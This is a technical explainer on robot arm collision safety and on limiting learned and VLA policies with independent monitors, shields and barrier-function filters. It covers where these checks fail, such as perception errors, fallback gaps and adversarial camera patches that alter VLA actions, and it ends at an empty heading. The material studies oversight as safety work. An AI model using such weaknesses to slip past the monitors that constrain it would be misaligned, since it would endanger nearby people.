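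Haddadin and colleagues compared several ways for a robot to react after detecting a collision, using a test rig that imitated a human arm, at 0.4 m per second. Stopping, or moving away from the force, kept the robot's displacement to about 10–12 mm, but the rig sprang back and hit the robot again. Letting the robot's arm float freely allowed more movement, but the force fell smoothly to zero in less than 400 milliseconds. The team recommended moving away first and then floating. None of the reactions reduced the first peak in force, which was over in less than 25 milliseconds.

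### A blow to the head

When DLR's arm hit a dummy's head at 2 m per second, the main force lasted only 6 to 10 milliseconds and was practically over before the torque in the joints began to rise. Haddadin and colleagues also tried an almost ideal detector, an accelerometer at the point of impact that triggered a reaction within a millisecond. The injury measurements did not improve, because the motors could not remove the arm's energy quickly enough. With a reflected mass of 4 kg, stopping the arm from 2 m per second in 5 milliseconds would take an average force of 1,600 N, more than ten times the weight the arm can lift.

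Softer joints did not help either. In simulations of the same collision, the HIC was 28.8 at all three joint stiffnesses tested, the arm's own and two lower ones. The gears and torque sensors already flexed enough to decouple the motors from the link during the impact.

This result is evidence against the idea that a softer joint always makes a robot safer, but it fits Bicchi and Tonietti's formula, in which the benefit also levels off once the joint is soft enough. Haddadin and colleagues did not extend their finding to very stiff, heavy industrial robots, where a spring could still decouple a large rotor from the link. They also thought softer joints might reduce the force on softer parts of the body, where contact lasts longer.

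The remaining ways to reduce the force of a hard blow from an arm like DLR's are a lighter link, a lower speed and padding. Padding also lengthens the collision. In the earlier jaw example, it delays the peak force from about 7 to 23 milliseconds, which might give a fast detector time to start reducing the force.

A springy joint can even be more dangerous at full speed. The spring can store energy early in a movement and release it later, so the link moves faster than the motor alone could drive it and hits harder. A robot with such joints therefore needs a speed limit on the link as well as the motor. But springs do protect the robot itself. In the dummy tests, impacts at 1 m per second or more overloaded the arm's joints for several milliseconds.

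### Where detection helps

Detection works better when the contact is softer or lasts longer. Haddadin and colleagues had a robot arm hit a volunteer's chest at 0.7 m per second while the volunteer stood relaxed and could not see it coming. The robot detected the contact in about 14 milliseconds, and the force stayed below about 75 N and fell to zero in less than 100 milliseconds. When the robot hit the volunteer's outstretched arm at 1.5 m per second, detection did not reduce the first peak in force, but it ended the push that followed.

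Collision detection also made the robot yield when it pushed a dummy's head at 0.2 m per second, which reduced the force bending the neck. Without detection, the force peaked briefly and then grew steadily as the neck bent.

Collision detection helps most in clamping, where the arm may keep pressing until something stops it. Haddadin and colleagues simulated the dangerous case of a nearly straight arm pressing on a clamped head. The elbow was passing through its straight position at the joint's top speed, and the head was 16 mm short of the arm's full reach. With a detection threshold of 2%, the arm reversed before the force was high enough to break the upper jaw. But detection cannot make every clamping collision safe, because a fast, heavy arm may break bone before its motors can respond.

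### The first arms on the market

DLR transferred its technology to KUKA, which based its Lightweight Robot on DLR's third design. Albu-Schäffer, Haddadin and colleagues wrote in *The DLR lightweight robot* (2007) that KUKA would bring the first arms to market "in the near future". By 2017, according to Haddadin and colleagues, their detection methods were in use in KUKA's later iiwa arm, ABB's YuMi and the robots of the German company Franka Emika.

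Universal Robots sold a cheaper arm with no torque sensors in its joints. According to the company's 2016 *History of the Cobots*, the Danish plastics and rubber supplier Linatex bought a UR5 in December 2008 to load and unload computer-controlled machine tools. Linatex put the robot beside its employees without a fence and programmed it through a touch screen. Universal Robots calls this the first sale of a collaborative robot, but doesn't detail the risk assessment behind the decision to leave out the fence.

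It is unclear what certification, if any, that arm had in 2008. Universal Robots' *User Manual* (2013) describes a certificate from the Danish Technological Institute, an officially recognised testing body, which concluded under ISO 10218 that the company's robots could not exceed 150 N, also the static force limit in the 2006 standard. Universal Robots also states that the control system meets PL d, but does not attribute that rating to the institute. Neither statement shows that the first UR5 met the same requirements, particularly since Linatex's arm was updated to a second-generation version in 2010.

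The evidence is clearer for Universal Robots' next two generations of robots. Universal Robots (2019) lists certificates for them from the German testing companies TÜV Rheinland and TÜV Nord. The certificates cover the robot standard, and the company says its safety functions are also certified under ISO 13849-1.

### Testing the UR5's force limit

The 2013 manual describes two software protections. One triggers a protective stop at a force below 150 N if the robot hits something. The other limits how far the torque in each joint can differ from the expected value. The manual also warns that the force limit "does not give protection against momentum".

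In CoRo Blog's *Should we fence the arms of Universal Robots?*, Ilian Bonev, a professor at the engineering school ÉTS in Montreal, reports independent tests of a UR5 arm. When the team programmed the arm to move far beyond a fixed force plate, the force peaked at slightly more than 200 N, and at low speeds the arm took up to two seconds to stop. When they programmed it to move only 50 mm beyond the plate and then return, it failed to detect the collisions. At higher speeds it struck the plate repeatedly, with a force of nearly 1,500 N, until someone pressed the emergency stop.

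Separate impact tests at 0.5 m per second, with loads of 1 to 5 kg, also produced up to 1,500 N. Bonev points out that these were impacts of metal on a fixed metal plate and that a standing person would not experience the same force. If the arm and load had a reflected mass of 10 kg, an impact at the same speed on the measuring springs described in the previous section, without the rubber layer, would produce about 250 N for the chest and 430 N for the hand. The chest result would be just within the later 280 N impact limit, but the hand result would be well above it.

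A certificate for 150 N can therefore be accurate for a steady push but provide little information about a fast impact. Bonev concluded that a UR5 could seriously hurt someone and that some installations needed a fence, though a fence might be excessive in many others.

### A safe arm and a safe application

The arm is only one part of a working robot. Universal Robots' *Safety FAQ* says that an arm without a tool counts as partly completed machinery, so it cannot carry a CE mark, the manufacturer's declaration that a product meets EU requirements. The company that installs the robot must assess the complete application. The 2013 manual lists hazards for that assessment, including sharp tools, sharp obstacles near the robot's path, fingers caught in the arm and objects that fall if the gripper loses power. It also warns that a heavy load could break a bone against a hard surface.

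Suppose a company fits a knife to a UR5 to open boxes. In Bonev's tests, a steady load of up to 100 N pushed the arm off its path but did not stop it, and about 77 N is enough for a knife to pierce bare skin. The knife could therefore injure someone without the robot detecting a collision.

Lowering the force limit would not solve the problem, because the arm would then press too lightly for most cutting jobs. If the tip of the knife touches 1 mm² of skin, the arm could press with only 2 N, about the weight of a 200 g object, before it exceeded the clamping pressure limit for the back of the hand. The company would instead have to cover the blade whenever it is not cutting, and keep people's hands away while it is. It could use a fence, or a scanner that stops the robot before anyone can reach the knife.

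The force limit would still offer some protection from the rest of the arm, for example if its elbow pressed on someone's chest. But the company needs a new risk assessment when it changes the tool, the load or the surroundings, even though the arm and its certificate stay the same.

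## Can fixed limits contain a learned policy?

A safety controller such as SafeMove works the same way whether a fixed program or a neural network moves the arm. This suggests that engineers could use a learned policy near people by letting it choose the motion while a separate controller enforces the limits. They would then not have to explain the network's output or test every motion it might produce.

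### The case for an independent monitor

The argument has five premises:

1. Whether a robot injures someone depends on physical quantities, such as distance, speed, mass, force and pressure.
2. Sensors can measure these quantities accurately and quickly enough.
3. Engineers can set limits such that any motion within them is acceptably safe.
4. The robot can reach a safe state, usually a standstill, from every state that the limits allow.
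5. The policy cannot change the monitor, its sensors or its limits.

If all five are true, the policy cannot cause an unacceptable injury, however poor its training was.

The crash tests of the 2000s showed that injuries from collisions and clamping depend on physical quantities such as speed and force. Other kinds of injury can happen while a robot's arm stays within every limit on speed and force, for example if it pours boiling water over someone's hand.

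The robot's position and speed are much easier to measure than a person's, because a scanner or camera may miss a hand or someone behind a shelf. A monitor that limits only the arm's zone and speed doesn't have to detect people, but the engineer must then assume that someone could be within reach at any time.

Limits are harder to set for a learned policy because they have to cover the worst contact and the longest stopping distance the arm could produce. Lower speeds can make up for this uncertainty, but *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* (Thumm, Balletshofer and colleagues, 2024) points out that even a light arm with a sharp tool can injure someone at 250 mm per second.

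An arm bolted to the floor can usually stop safely. But a stopped arm may still be trapping someone, and a two-legged robot may fall over when it loses power.

Separate hardware can prevent the policy from changing the limits, but the policy still determines how often the monitor has to act. In the earlier example of 10,000 arms, few monitor failures mattered because well-tested programs rarely took an arm out of its zone. In one set of tests near people, described below, learned policies without a monitor broke their safety limits 56% of the time. At that rate, most dangerous monitor failures would soon allow a violation.

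The argument is therefore strongest for a fixed arm with a blunt tool and low limits on speed and force. To let the arm move faster, engineers need a system that tracks people and acts before the arm gets too close.

### Stopping the robot

The simplest design only stops the robot. It needs no model of the policy or the task, and engineers can build it from certified parts. Its drawback is lost production, which Thumm and colleagues measured.

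Researchers recorded the movements of six people who worked within reach of a stationary robot arm. The participants stacked blocks, solved a puzzle, drove screws and assembled robot parts, for three minutes per task. The researchers then simulated how far the arm would have moved along a pick-and-place path under different safety rules. When the arm stopped whenever someone was within 1.17 m of its base, it covered 6.8% of the distance it would have covered without a safety rule. With a constant speed limit of 250 mm per second, it covered 38.5%. With a system that tracked each body part and stopped the arm at the last safe moment, it covered 59.2%.

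The fixed zone performed so badly because the tasks kept people inside it almost all the time. It would perform much better in a factory where someone walks past twice an hour.

### Switching to a trusted controller

A second design pairs the policy with a simple controller that engineers can analyse completely. The policy moves the robot only as long as the simple controller could still take over and bring the robot to a safe state. Researchers call this a shield. The one that Thumm and colleagues built, SARA shield, repeats these steps about 167 times a second:

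1. It turns the next action into an intended movement lasting one control step, about 6 milliseconds.
2. It adds a failsafe movement that brakes the arm along the same path.
3. It calculates all the space the arm could occupy during both movements, and all the space each part of a person's body could reach in the same time.
4. If the two spaces don't overlap, the arm makes the intended movement. If they do, the arm follows the failsafe movement that passed the check in an earlier step.

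The safety proof is by induction and doesn't depend on how good the policy is. The arm starts at a standstill, which counts as safe. It makes each new movement only after the shield has checked a way to stop at the end of that movement, so a checked stop is always available.

Reachability analysis calculates everywhere a system could go. The shield assumes people move at up to 1.6 m per second in any direction. If the arm needs 0.3 s to stop, a hand could be anywhere within 48 cm of its last measured position, plus an allowance for sensor error and delay. If the arm is moving slowly enough to stop in 0.1 s, that radius shrinks to 16 cm. The protective separation distance uses similar assumptions, but the shield applies them to the arm's actual path, so the arm can keep moving fast if it isn't heading towards anyone.

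SARA shield also allows contact if the arm's kinetic energy is low enough. It first checks whether the arm could clamp someone. Clamping is possible only if the person could be between the arm and a surface such as a table, the gap is narrow enough, and the arm is moving towards that surface. For a tool with an edge, the shield allows 0.02 joules against a clamped hand and 0.375 joules against a free one.

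The arm in these tests had a reflected mass of about 4.3 kg, so those energies correspond to speeds of 0.10 m per second when the hand could be clamped and 0.42 m per second when it couldn't. The usual limit of 0.25 m per second is therefore more than twice what this shield allows in the first case and lower than necessary in the second.

With this distinction, the simulated arm covered 92.6% of its path. A real arm with a person working beside it covered about 94%, compared with 56% under the system that stopped the arm at the last moment. The researchers also drove the arm into a force-measuring device and a pendulum, and no reading exceeded its limit.

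These tests show how much work a shielded arm can do, but the arm followed a preset path, not a learned policy. The energy limits are inconsistent. For a free impact on the hand, they allow 0.49 joules from a blunt surface but 2 joules from a wedge, because the blunt limit comes from the ISO standard and the wedge limit from a study of skin damage. The researchers also assume people don't actively move into a harmful contact.

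### A shield around learned policies

*From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment* (Römer, Balletshofer and colleagues, 2025) applies a similar shield to learned policies. Most of these were diffusion policies, which generate a short sequence of movements by starting with random numbers and removing the noise in steps. Earlier shields could handle only one target position at a time, so the arm either stopped at each one or skipped some. The new shield joins the whole sequence into a smooth path and slows or stops the arm without steering it off that path.

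The team tested the shield on a real arm in three tasks. The robot sorted blocks while a person took some of them from the same table, picked blocks from a person's moving hand, and put a fork into a mouth. Each combination of policy and task had 30 runs. Without the shield, the policies broke the limits in every run, for an average of 56% of the time. With it, they never broke the limits, and their average success rate was 80%, compared with 79% without it.

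A violation here means that the arm could have reached a person with more energy than the limit for that task, given how fast people can move, even if it hit no one. The count was zero partly because the shield enforces the same limits that the researchers used to count violations. The more informative result is that enforcing those limits reduced task success almost not at all.

The feeding task shows how strict such limits can be. To protect the eyes, the team allowed only 0.001 joules, the kinetic energy of a 4 kg reflected mass moving at about 22 mm per second. The robot succeeded in 63% of runs both with and without the shield. The measured runs used a printed face with a hole for the mouth, and the robot fed a real person only as a demonstration.

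### Making the smallest change to a command

A third design changes the policy's command only as much as safety requires. This kind of safety filter usually relies on a control barrier function, written h, which is positive in safe states, zero at the boundary and negative beyond it. The filter allows only commands that satisfy

rate of change of h ≥ −gain × h

The closer the robot is to the boundary, the more slowly it may approach. If the robot starts in a safe state and every command satisfies the condition, h never becomes negative.

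For the distance between a robot and a person, the function can be

h = present distance − minimum distance

Suppose the minimum distance is 0.5 m, the current distance is 0.8 m and the gain is 2 per second. Then the margin h is 0.3 m, and the distance may shrink by at most 2 × 0.3 = 0.6 m per second. If the person is standing still and the policy commands 1 m per second towards them, the filter cuts the speed to 0.6 m per second. At a distance of 0.6 m, the limit is 0.2 m per second. If the robot keeps approaching at the limit, about 0.04 m of the initial 0.3 m margin remains after one second.

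If the person walks towards the robot at 1.6 m per second, the condition still allows the distance to shrink by only 0.6 m per second, so the robot has to retreat at 1 m per second. The required speed rises towards 1.6 m per second as the margin disappears. A robot with one metre of space behind it would run out of room in about 0.8 s. After that, no command would satisfy the condition, and the filter would need a fallback such as full braking.

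In three dimensions, the filter calculates

the command u that minimises |u − policy's command|², subject to the barrier condition

The filter leaves the policy's command unchanged if it satisfies the condition. If the policy commands 1 m per second towards the person and 0.5 m per second sideways, the filter reduces the speed towards the person to 0.6 m per second and keeps the sideways speed the same. A real arm has a condition for each pair of points that could collide, and a computer solves them together many times a second.

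A higher gain lets the robot approach faster and brake later. But this simple barrier function assumes that the robot can change speed instantly, which a real arm can't. Parma and colleagues therefore based their barrier function on the smallest distance there would be between the robot and the person during a complete stop, using the separation rules of ISO 10218 and the person's measured acceleration.

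In the simulations described earlier, the filter that could steer the arm freely completed 994 laps but reached only 63% of the points on its path. A version that had to stay near the path completed 789 laps and reached 93% of the points. None of these controllers used a learned policy.

The team also tested a real UR10e arm, using a camera to track a person. Sometimes the person was already inside the minimum distance while the arm was still moving towards them, because it could not reverse immediately. The team shows these moments in a graph but doesn't count them. A mathematical guarantee holds only while the real arm and person match its assumptions, and in these tests they sometimes did not.

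### Filters around VLAs

To protect objects that nobody has measured in advance, a filter around a VLA has to locate them in camera images. *VLSA* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes an early system, AEGIS. A vision-language model names the object most likely to be in the way, an object detector finds it in the image, and a depth camera measures its position. The system then encloses the object and the gripper in ellipsoids (stretched spheres) and uses a barrier function to keep the two apart. It protects only against collisions with the gripper, so the robot's forearm can still knock over a glass.

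In *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards*, Agarwal (2026) extended this to the wrist and forearm using five ellipsoids, and tracked the object as it moved. In simulated scenes with stationary objects, protecting the wrist and forearm as well as the gripper reduced the share of runs with collisions from 31% to 25%.

*VLPSA* (Wilkinson, Fourney and colleagues, 2026) applies a barrier function to the whole arm and anything it is holding. The system divides the workspace into small cells, marks the occupied ones, and then solves Poisson's equation to get a smooth function that is zero at the surface of every obstacle and positive in free space. It uses this function as the barrier function for many points on the arm. It also enlarges the obstacles by the spacing between those points, so that no part of the arm between them can touch an obstacle. When the gripper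 picks something up, the system adds points around the object.

In *Intervention-Robust VLA*, Huang, Chang and colleagues (2026) tested two VLAs, π0.5 and GR00T N1.5, on a real arm that had to put a sponge in a basket or close a drawer. An obstacle blocked the direct route in every run.

The table compares these results with the shield of Römer and colleagues. Task success includes runs with collisions or violations.

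| Filter | Test | Collisions or violations, without → with filter | Task success, without → with filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Römer and colleagues | Real arm near people, with a printed face for feeding | 56% → 0% of the time | 79% → 80% |
| Hu and colleagues, as rerun by Agarwal | Simulation, stationary objects | 83% → 31% of runs | 60% → 65% |
| Agarwal | Simulation, mostly moving objects | 66% → 27% of runs | 63% → 61% |
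| Agarwal | Real arm, hand-carried objects | 11 → 3 of 16 runs | 13 → 11 of 16 runs |
| Wilkinson and colleagues | Simulation | 77% → 9% of runs | Higher with the filter |
| Huang and colleagues, π0.5 | Real arm, obstacles | 100% → 0% of runs | 30–45% → 5% |
| Huang and colleagues, GR00T N1.5 | Real arm, obstacles | 100% → 0% of runs | 35–70% → 40% |

Every filter made the robot safer, but the simulated results do not measure injury rates. Agarwal counted a collision whenever an object moved more than 1 mm from where it should have been. When only runs in which the robot touched the object are counted, the filter reduced collisions from 54% to 13%.

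Only the first row contains a measurement of safety around people. Wilkinson and colleagues also ran their filter on a real arm while people interfered with the arm's work, but only as a demonstration.

The effect on task success varied much more. A filter can help when a collision would have ruined the task, which may explain the gains in some simulations. In Huang and colleagues' tests, obstacles always blocked the direct route, so the robot had to find another way to finish, and policies trained mostly on the direct route usually failed.

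### Errors in locating people

A filter acts on the estimated distance, not the true one. In the earlier example, suppose the person is 0.6 m away but the camera system estimates 0.8 m. The filter then allows 0.6 m per second instead of 0.2. If the error persists, the robot can come within 0.3 m of the person while the calculated distance never falls below the minimum of 0.5 m. Adding 0.2 m to the minimum distance would solve this only if the error could never exceed 0.2 m. If the camera misses a person completely, there is no distance to enter into the formula.

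The theorem of Hu and colleagues assumes that the system has identified the obstacle correctly and that the ellipsoids enclose both the obstacle and the gripper. Wilkinson and colleagues require the perception system never to underestimate an obstacle's size. Thumm and colleagues assume a known maximum for the error and delay in measuring people. Their experiments used a motion-tracking system, which few factories or homes would have.

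Agarwal measured how much these errors reduced the filter's protection. In scenes where the object moved 300 mm, the robot collided in 46% of runs without the filter. The rate was 30% when the filter kept using the object's original position, 22% with camera tracking and 18% with the exact position and shape. Better perception could therefore prevent some of the remaining collisions, but most of them happened even with perfect information.

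Several approximations may account for those. The filter predicted the movement of the wrist and forearm only roughly, and its barrier condition did not include the object's speed. If no command satisfied all the conditions, the robot carried out the policy's original command. A safety system should block that command instead. When Parma and colleagues' filter finds no valid command, it brakes the arm as hard as it can.

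Average results can also hide a consistent mistake. In six of Agarwal's 624 runs, the vision-language model gave the object the same plausible but wrong name, so the filter protected a different object.

### Research software and safety ratings

These filters are research software, and none of the papers reports a performance level for its filter. Parma and colleagues wrote theirs in Python and ran it on a desktop processor. The filter missed its 2-millisecond deadline in 0.0004% of control cycles, or about seven times an hour at 500 cycles a second. Each time, the arm repeated its previous command for one cycle. This is usually harmless, but a safety-rated system needs evidence about the rare cases in which it is not.

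Agarwal's filter took only about 2 milliseconds per step, but it ran on the same laptop chip as the VLA, so a fault in the chip or its power supply could disable both at once. Thumm and colleagues call their shield certifiable because its calculations account for delays and measurement errors, but a certificate would also have to cover the computer, the sensors and how the software was developed.

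Successful trials can't replace that work. Huang and colleagues ran the filter 240 times in familiar conditions without a collision. That result is still statistically consistent with a true rate as high as about one collision in 80 runs, whereas PL d requires fewer than one dangerous failure per million hours.

Two surveys suggest that these problems are general. In *Vision-Language-Action Safety*, Li, Yin and colleagues (2026) warn that a correct safety decision may take so long to compute that it comes too late, and they list a unified system for safety during operation as an open problem. In *Robotic Foundation Models for Industrial Control*, Kube, Hadwiger and Meisen (2026) assessed 324 large robot models against 149 criteria for industrial use and found that even the best met only a fraction of them. A language model helped make the 48,276 judgements, which the researchers checked against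 experts' opinions, so the overall pattern is more reliable than any single score.

One practical answer is to use two layers. A certified monitor stops the robot if it exceeds simple limits on zone, speed and force. A research filter steers or slows the robot before it reaches those limits. The monitor still protects people if the filter fails. It also has to act less often when the filter works, so a dangerous failure of the monitor is less likely to matter. But the outer limits must be safe without the filter, so this arrangement can't justify a higher speed near people.

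### How corrections can confuse a policy

Most VLAs learn by imitating demonstrations, so their training data come from positions a human operator passed through. If a filter pushes the arm 20 cm to one side to avoid an obstacle, the cameras may show a scene unlike anything in the data. The policy's next command is less reliable and may steer the arm back towards the obstacle. The filter corrects it again, and the arm can end up hovering safely without finishing its task.

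Agarwal found this drawback even though overall task success hardly changed. In the scenes with stationary objects, the share of runs in which the robot avoided the object but failed the task rose from 1.5% to 22%.

Römer and colleagues compared the two approaches in the block-sorting task with a person. Their shield, which only brakes the arm along its path, succeeded in 80% of runs, and a barrier-function filter succeeded in 43%. In three simulated tasks with a ball moving over the table, the average success rates were 69% for the shield and 4% for the filter. The filter often pushed the real arm into positions outside the training data, from which the policy had difficulty recovering.

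Braking along the path avoids this because the arm visits only positions that the policy chose. The team also left speed out of the policy's inputs, so the network receives the same input whether the arm is moving slowly or fast. But braking alone doesn't help if a stationary object such as a box blocks the path, because it may stay there, whereas a person will usually move away.

Training can help with that problem. Huang and colleagues trained the policies on demonstrations in which the operator completed the task by different routes, such as curving left or right, while keeping the total number of demonstrations the same. With the filter on, task success rose from 5% to between 65% and 90% for π0.5, and from 40% to between 70% and 90% for GR00T N1.5. Some of these policies were trained without any obstacles in the way. The varied demonstrations helped because they widened the range of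 positions from which the policies could finish the task.

The π0.5 policies still needed the filter after the varied training. Without it, they avoided collisions in only 65–80% of runs with familiar obstacles and 35–50% with unfamiliar ones.

The filter can also be active during training. In *Provably Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation in Human Environments*, Thumm and Althoff (2022) used a filter called a shield while a simulated robot learned by trial and error near simulated people, whose movements came from motion-capture recordings. The shield stopped the robot before anyone came within the robot's range. It also improved learning, because collisions no longer cut training attempts short. A policy trained this way is already adapted to the shield's interventions, but it may need retraining if engineers later change the limits.

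Another option, which Agarwal suggests, is to feed the filter's corrections back to the policy so that it can plan a different route. A VLA typically produces several movements at a time, and Agarwal's had no information about corrections until it calculated the next group.

### What an object is

A geometric filter treats a sponge and a kitchen knife of the same size alike because it has no information about which one could cut someone. It also has no information about whether a cup is full. Hu and colleagues also describe the opposite problem, in which a filter that treats every object as an obstacle keeps the robot away from the one it is supposed to pick up.

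They let a vision-language model choose the obstacle. Other researchers have added rules that depend on meaning. *Your Model Already Knows*, a 2026 paper on VLA filters, cites work by Brunke and colleagues that uses barrier functions to enforce such rules without changing the policy.

A rule of this kind can be as exact as a distance limit once someone has put it into numbers. For example, a full cup might have a maximum tilt of 20°. If the cup is already tilted 14° and the filter has a gain of 2 per second, the robot could tilt it further at no more than 12° per second. But the rule applies only if the system has recognised that the cup is full, so if a learned model classifies it as empty, the filter will let the robot turn it upside down.

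## Can a learned component be certified for safety?

A neural network that stops a robot when it recognises a person is part of a safety function. So is a learned model that must classify a cup as empty before the robot may tilt it. An ordinary safety function's performance level is based on a calculated rate of hardware failures and evidence of careful development. Neither shows how often a neural network will give a wrong answer.

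### Random and systematic failures

A random hardware failure occurs when a part wears out or breaks. Nobody can predict when a particular relay will weld shut, but a manufacturer can test many relays and estimate how many will do so per million operations. The estimate also applies to a new machine if its relay switches a similar load.

A systematic failure results from a mistake in the specification, the design or the program, such as a programmer entering a braking distance as 0.2 m instead of 0.4 m. Life tests on the parts would not reveal such a mistake.

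Standards such as ISO 13849-1 and IEC 61508 control systematic failures through the development process, in which a team traces each requirement to the code that fulfils it. The process becomes stricter as the required safety level rises. It should leave few dangerous mistakes, but the standards assign no rate to systematic failures, and nobody can calculate how many mistakes remain.

### Why a neural network fits neither treatment

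The processor that runs a neural network can break like any other, and two processors that compare results will usually detect the fault. But if the network misses a person crouching behind a cart, both processors will miss them, because they run the same network. A trained network normally gives the same output for the same input, so its mistakes are systematic, like software bugs.

The usual process for preventing such mistakes starts from a specification. An engineer can specify that a robot must stop when someone comes within 1.3 m, but nobody can list all the patterns of pixels that could depict a person, which is why engineers train networks on examples.

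Learned policies have the same problem. According to Li and colleagues, most VLAs learn from demonstrations by making the demonstrator's actions as probable as possible, given the camera images and the instruction. A rule against pressing someone's hand onto a table affects such a policy only as far as the demonstrations reflect it. OpenVLA, one of the models they discuss, has 7 billion parameters, and a reviewer can't trace the rule to any of them.

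Engineers could instead measure how often a network is wrong and treat the result like a hardware failure rate, but that rate depends on what is in front of the camera. Suppose a detector misses 1 in 100 crouching people and 1 in a million standing people. In a warehouse where 1% of the people approaching the robot are crouching, it misses about 1 person in 10,000. In a warehouse with low shelves, where 20% are crouching, the same detector misses 1 in 500.

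Changes to a learned component are also harder to contain. A programmer who corrects a braking distance changes one number and can find every function that uses it. Retraining can change all of a network's parameters at once. The new version may detect crouching people better and people carrying large boxes worse, so the team has to repeat every test.

### The arithmetic of testing

Without a specification to check against, the most direct evidence is a long period of operation without a dangerous event. If such events occur at random and at a constant rate, the chance of seeing none in N hours is

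e^(−rate × N)

The chance of seeing no events in a test of N hours falls to 5% when the event rate multiplied by N is about 3. If the true rate were higher than 3/N, the test would produce at least one event more than 95% of the time. When a test produces no events, statisticians call 3/N the 95% upper bound on the rate.

The PL d limit is one dangerous failure per million hours. To show by testing alone that a component meets it, the component must run for 3 million hours without a dangerous failure. The table gives the test hours needed for other failure rates.

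| Dangerous failures per hour, below | Event-free hours needed | Time with 100 robots running day and night |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 30 hours |
| 3 in 1,000,000 (PL c) | 1 million | 1.1 years |
| 1 in 1,000,000 (PL d) | 3 million | 3.4 years |
| 1 in 10,000,000 (PL e) | 30 million | 34 years |

Even a good component could fail the test. A component that averages one dangerous event per ten million hours, a tenth of the maximum rate for PL d, still has a 26% chance of having one during the 3 million hours. A test with one event has to last about 4.7 million hours to support the same claim.

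Relay makers avoid most of this wait by wearing out many copies of a part on a test bench. A switch that operates once a second completes a million operations in 12 days. A simulator can also speed up tests of a neural network, but it can't include situations its designers haven't thought of.

### What 65,000 hours show

Agility Robotics makes Digit, a two-legged robot that moves bins in warehouses and factories. By September 2026 the company had logged more than 65,000 hours of operation, according to Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026). If no dangerous event occurred in those hours, the upper bound on the rate of such events would be 3/65,000 per hour, or one in about 21,700 hours. That is about 46 times the PL d limit. The true rate could be far lower, but 65,000 hours are too few to show it.

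The figure also counts operating hours, not hours near people. Earlier Digits had to work behind physical barriers, so a system for detecting people would have had little to detect. The number of times someone approaches the robot is a better measure for such a system, because a robot approached once a day collects evidence much more slowly than one approached ten times an hour.

The hours also came from particular sites, so a million hours with trained adults in bright light would provide little evidence about a dim loading bay or a visiting child. Ordinary operating hours also don't include someone trying to fool the robot. Li and colleagues describe attacks in which a printed patch in the camera's view changes a VLA's actions. The 3/N bound doesn't apply to such attacks, because an attacker doesn't choose inputs at random.

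The count of operating hours restarts with a new model version if the change could affect the component's output in a dangerous situation. Retraining always could, and so could a new camera or a different mounting height, but a new battery normally could not. Agility's latest robot, Digit 5, has new sensors and AI software for detecting people, so the operating hours of earlier models are little evidence of how well it detects them.

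Frequent updates make the problem worse. If a company retrains its detector every month, it needs about 4,200 robots running day and night to collect 3 million hours before the next version. It can help to run the new detector on old camera recordings and check whether it finds the same people. This doesn't work as well for a policy, because a new policy would have moved the robot differently and the recording doesn't show what would have happened next.

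### Detecting people with a scanner or a camera

Person detection is a useful test case because certified devices already do it without learning. To test a safety laser scanner, engineers can place a dark cylinder of the specified width at different points in the protective field and check that the scanner responds. The laws of optics give them good reason to expect the same result between those points.

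Unlike the scanner, a learned camera system could detect a hand above the scanning plane, ignore a cardboard box, or slow the robot earlier for a child. But no standard test object represents every person, so a tester would need people of different sizes in different clothes, postures and lighting. Even if the system detected people standing and kneeling in tests, that would not guarantee it would detect someone bending over.

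The required accuracy is also very high. If people approach a robot ten times an hour, the detector can miss no more than one approach in 10 million to keep dangerous failures to one in a million hours. A detector that misses only 1 in 10,000 would leave someone unprotected every 1,000 hours.

When a camera-based detector misses a person in one image, it will probably miss them in the next, because consecutive images show the same person in the same clothes and light. Treating each image as an independent chance to detect the person would therefore make the system look much safer than it is. At 30 images a second, a detector that misses a person in one image out of ten would almost never miss them for a whole second if its misses were independent.

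### Judging imminent collisions

Some researchers want to use vision-language models, which interpret images and answer in words, to monitor robots. Wang, Xu and Huang tested three such models on simulated indoor scenes of a robot and a person (*Probing Collision Grounding in Vision-Language Models for Safe Human–Robot Collaboration*, 2026). Each clip showed three moments. In one task, the model had to decide whether the robot was safe, touching an object or touching a person. In the other, it had to predict whether either kind of collision would happen within about a second.

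The researchers scored the answers by macro-F1. This measure combines the share of warnings that are correct with the share of events that the model catches, then averages the result over the three possible answers, and a perfect score is 100. The best model scored 56.2 on the current situation and 51.2 on imminent collisions. A human expert who saw some of the same clips from all the camera angles scored 74.1 and 75.3.

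False warnings were common. When the robot and person were close but did not collide, GPT-5.5 wrongly predicted a collision in 74% of clips and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 70%. The expert, using the same camera angles, did so in 22%. Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6, a model trained for robotics, gave fewer false warnings, but its overall score was no better. The models also often missed contact that was already happening, recognising on average 39% of collisions with a person and 21.5% of those with furniture or walls.

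Wang and colleagues then gave GPT-5.5 real recordings of a robot moving among people and asked whether the robot was dangerously close to anyone. It was right in 52% of clips, about the rate expected from guessing. Its distance estimates were only weakly related to the measured distances, so the simulator's graphics alone do not explain the poor results.

These results are strong evidence against using any of the three models as the only safeguard. They are weaker evidence against camera-based monitors in general, because detecting people is an easier task than also judging the robot's shape and path, and a network can be trained for detection alone. The models date from spring 2026, and newer ones may score higher. But even a score of 99 would not show that a monitor misses fewer than one approach in 10 million.

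### The ISO/IEC guidance

The main international guidance on AI in safety functions is ISO/IEC TR 5469, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024). Functional safety is the part of safety that depends on a control system working correctly. The document distinguishes using AI inside a safety function, using a conventional safety function to protect people from equipment that AI controls, and using AI to help develop a safety function.

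When a conventional monitor supervises a robot's learned policy, engineers can use existing standards for the monitor. New kinds of evidence are needed only when a learned part does the protecting itself, such as a camera system that recognises people. Separating the two cases keeps the hardest problem as small as possible.

However, TR 5469 is a technical report. As the certification company Nemko explains, it offers information and good practice but sets no mandatory requirements. A manufacturer can follow all its advice and still not have shown that a detector meets PL d.

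Its successor, TS 22440, will contain requirements. DIN, the German standards body, says on its project page *Artificial intelligence* that Part 1 covers properties, risk factors, methods and architectures for the same three uses of AI. Engineers are supposed to apply it together with existing functional safety standards. According to BSI, the series covers all kinds of AI, gives specific details on machine learning and considers how security threats can affect safety.

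TS 22440 was still a draft in spring 2026. ISO/IEC closed the comment period on the committee draft of Part 3, which contains examples, on April 11. Once published, the specification should give testing bodies a common basis for judging a learned component, but a requirement to show good performance does not establish how many tests are enough.

### Safety cases

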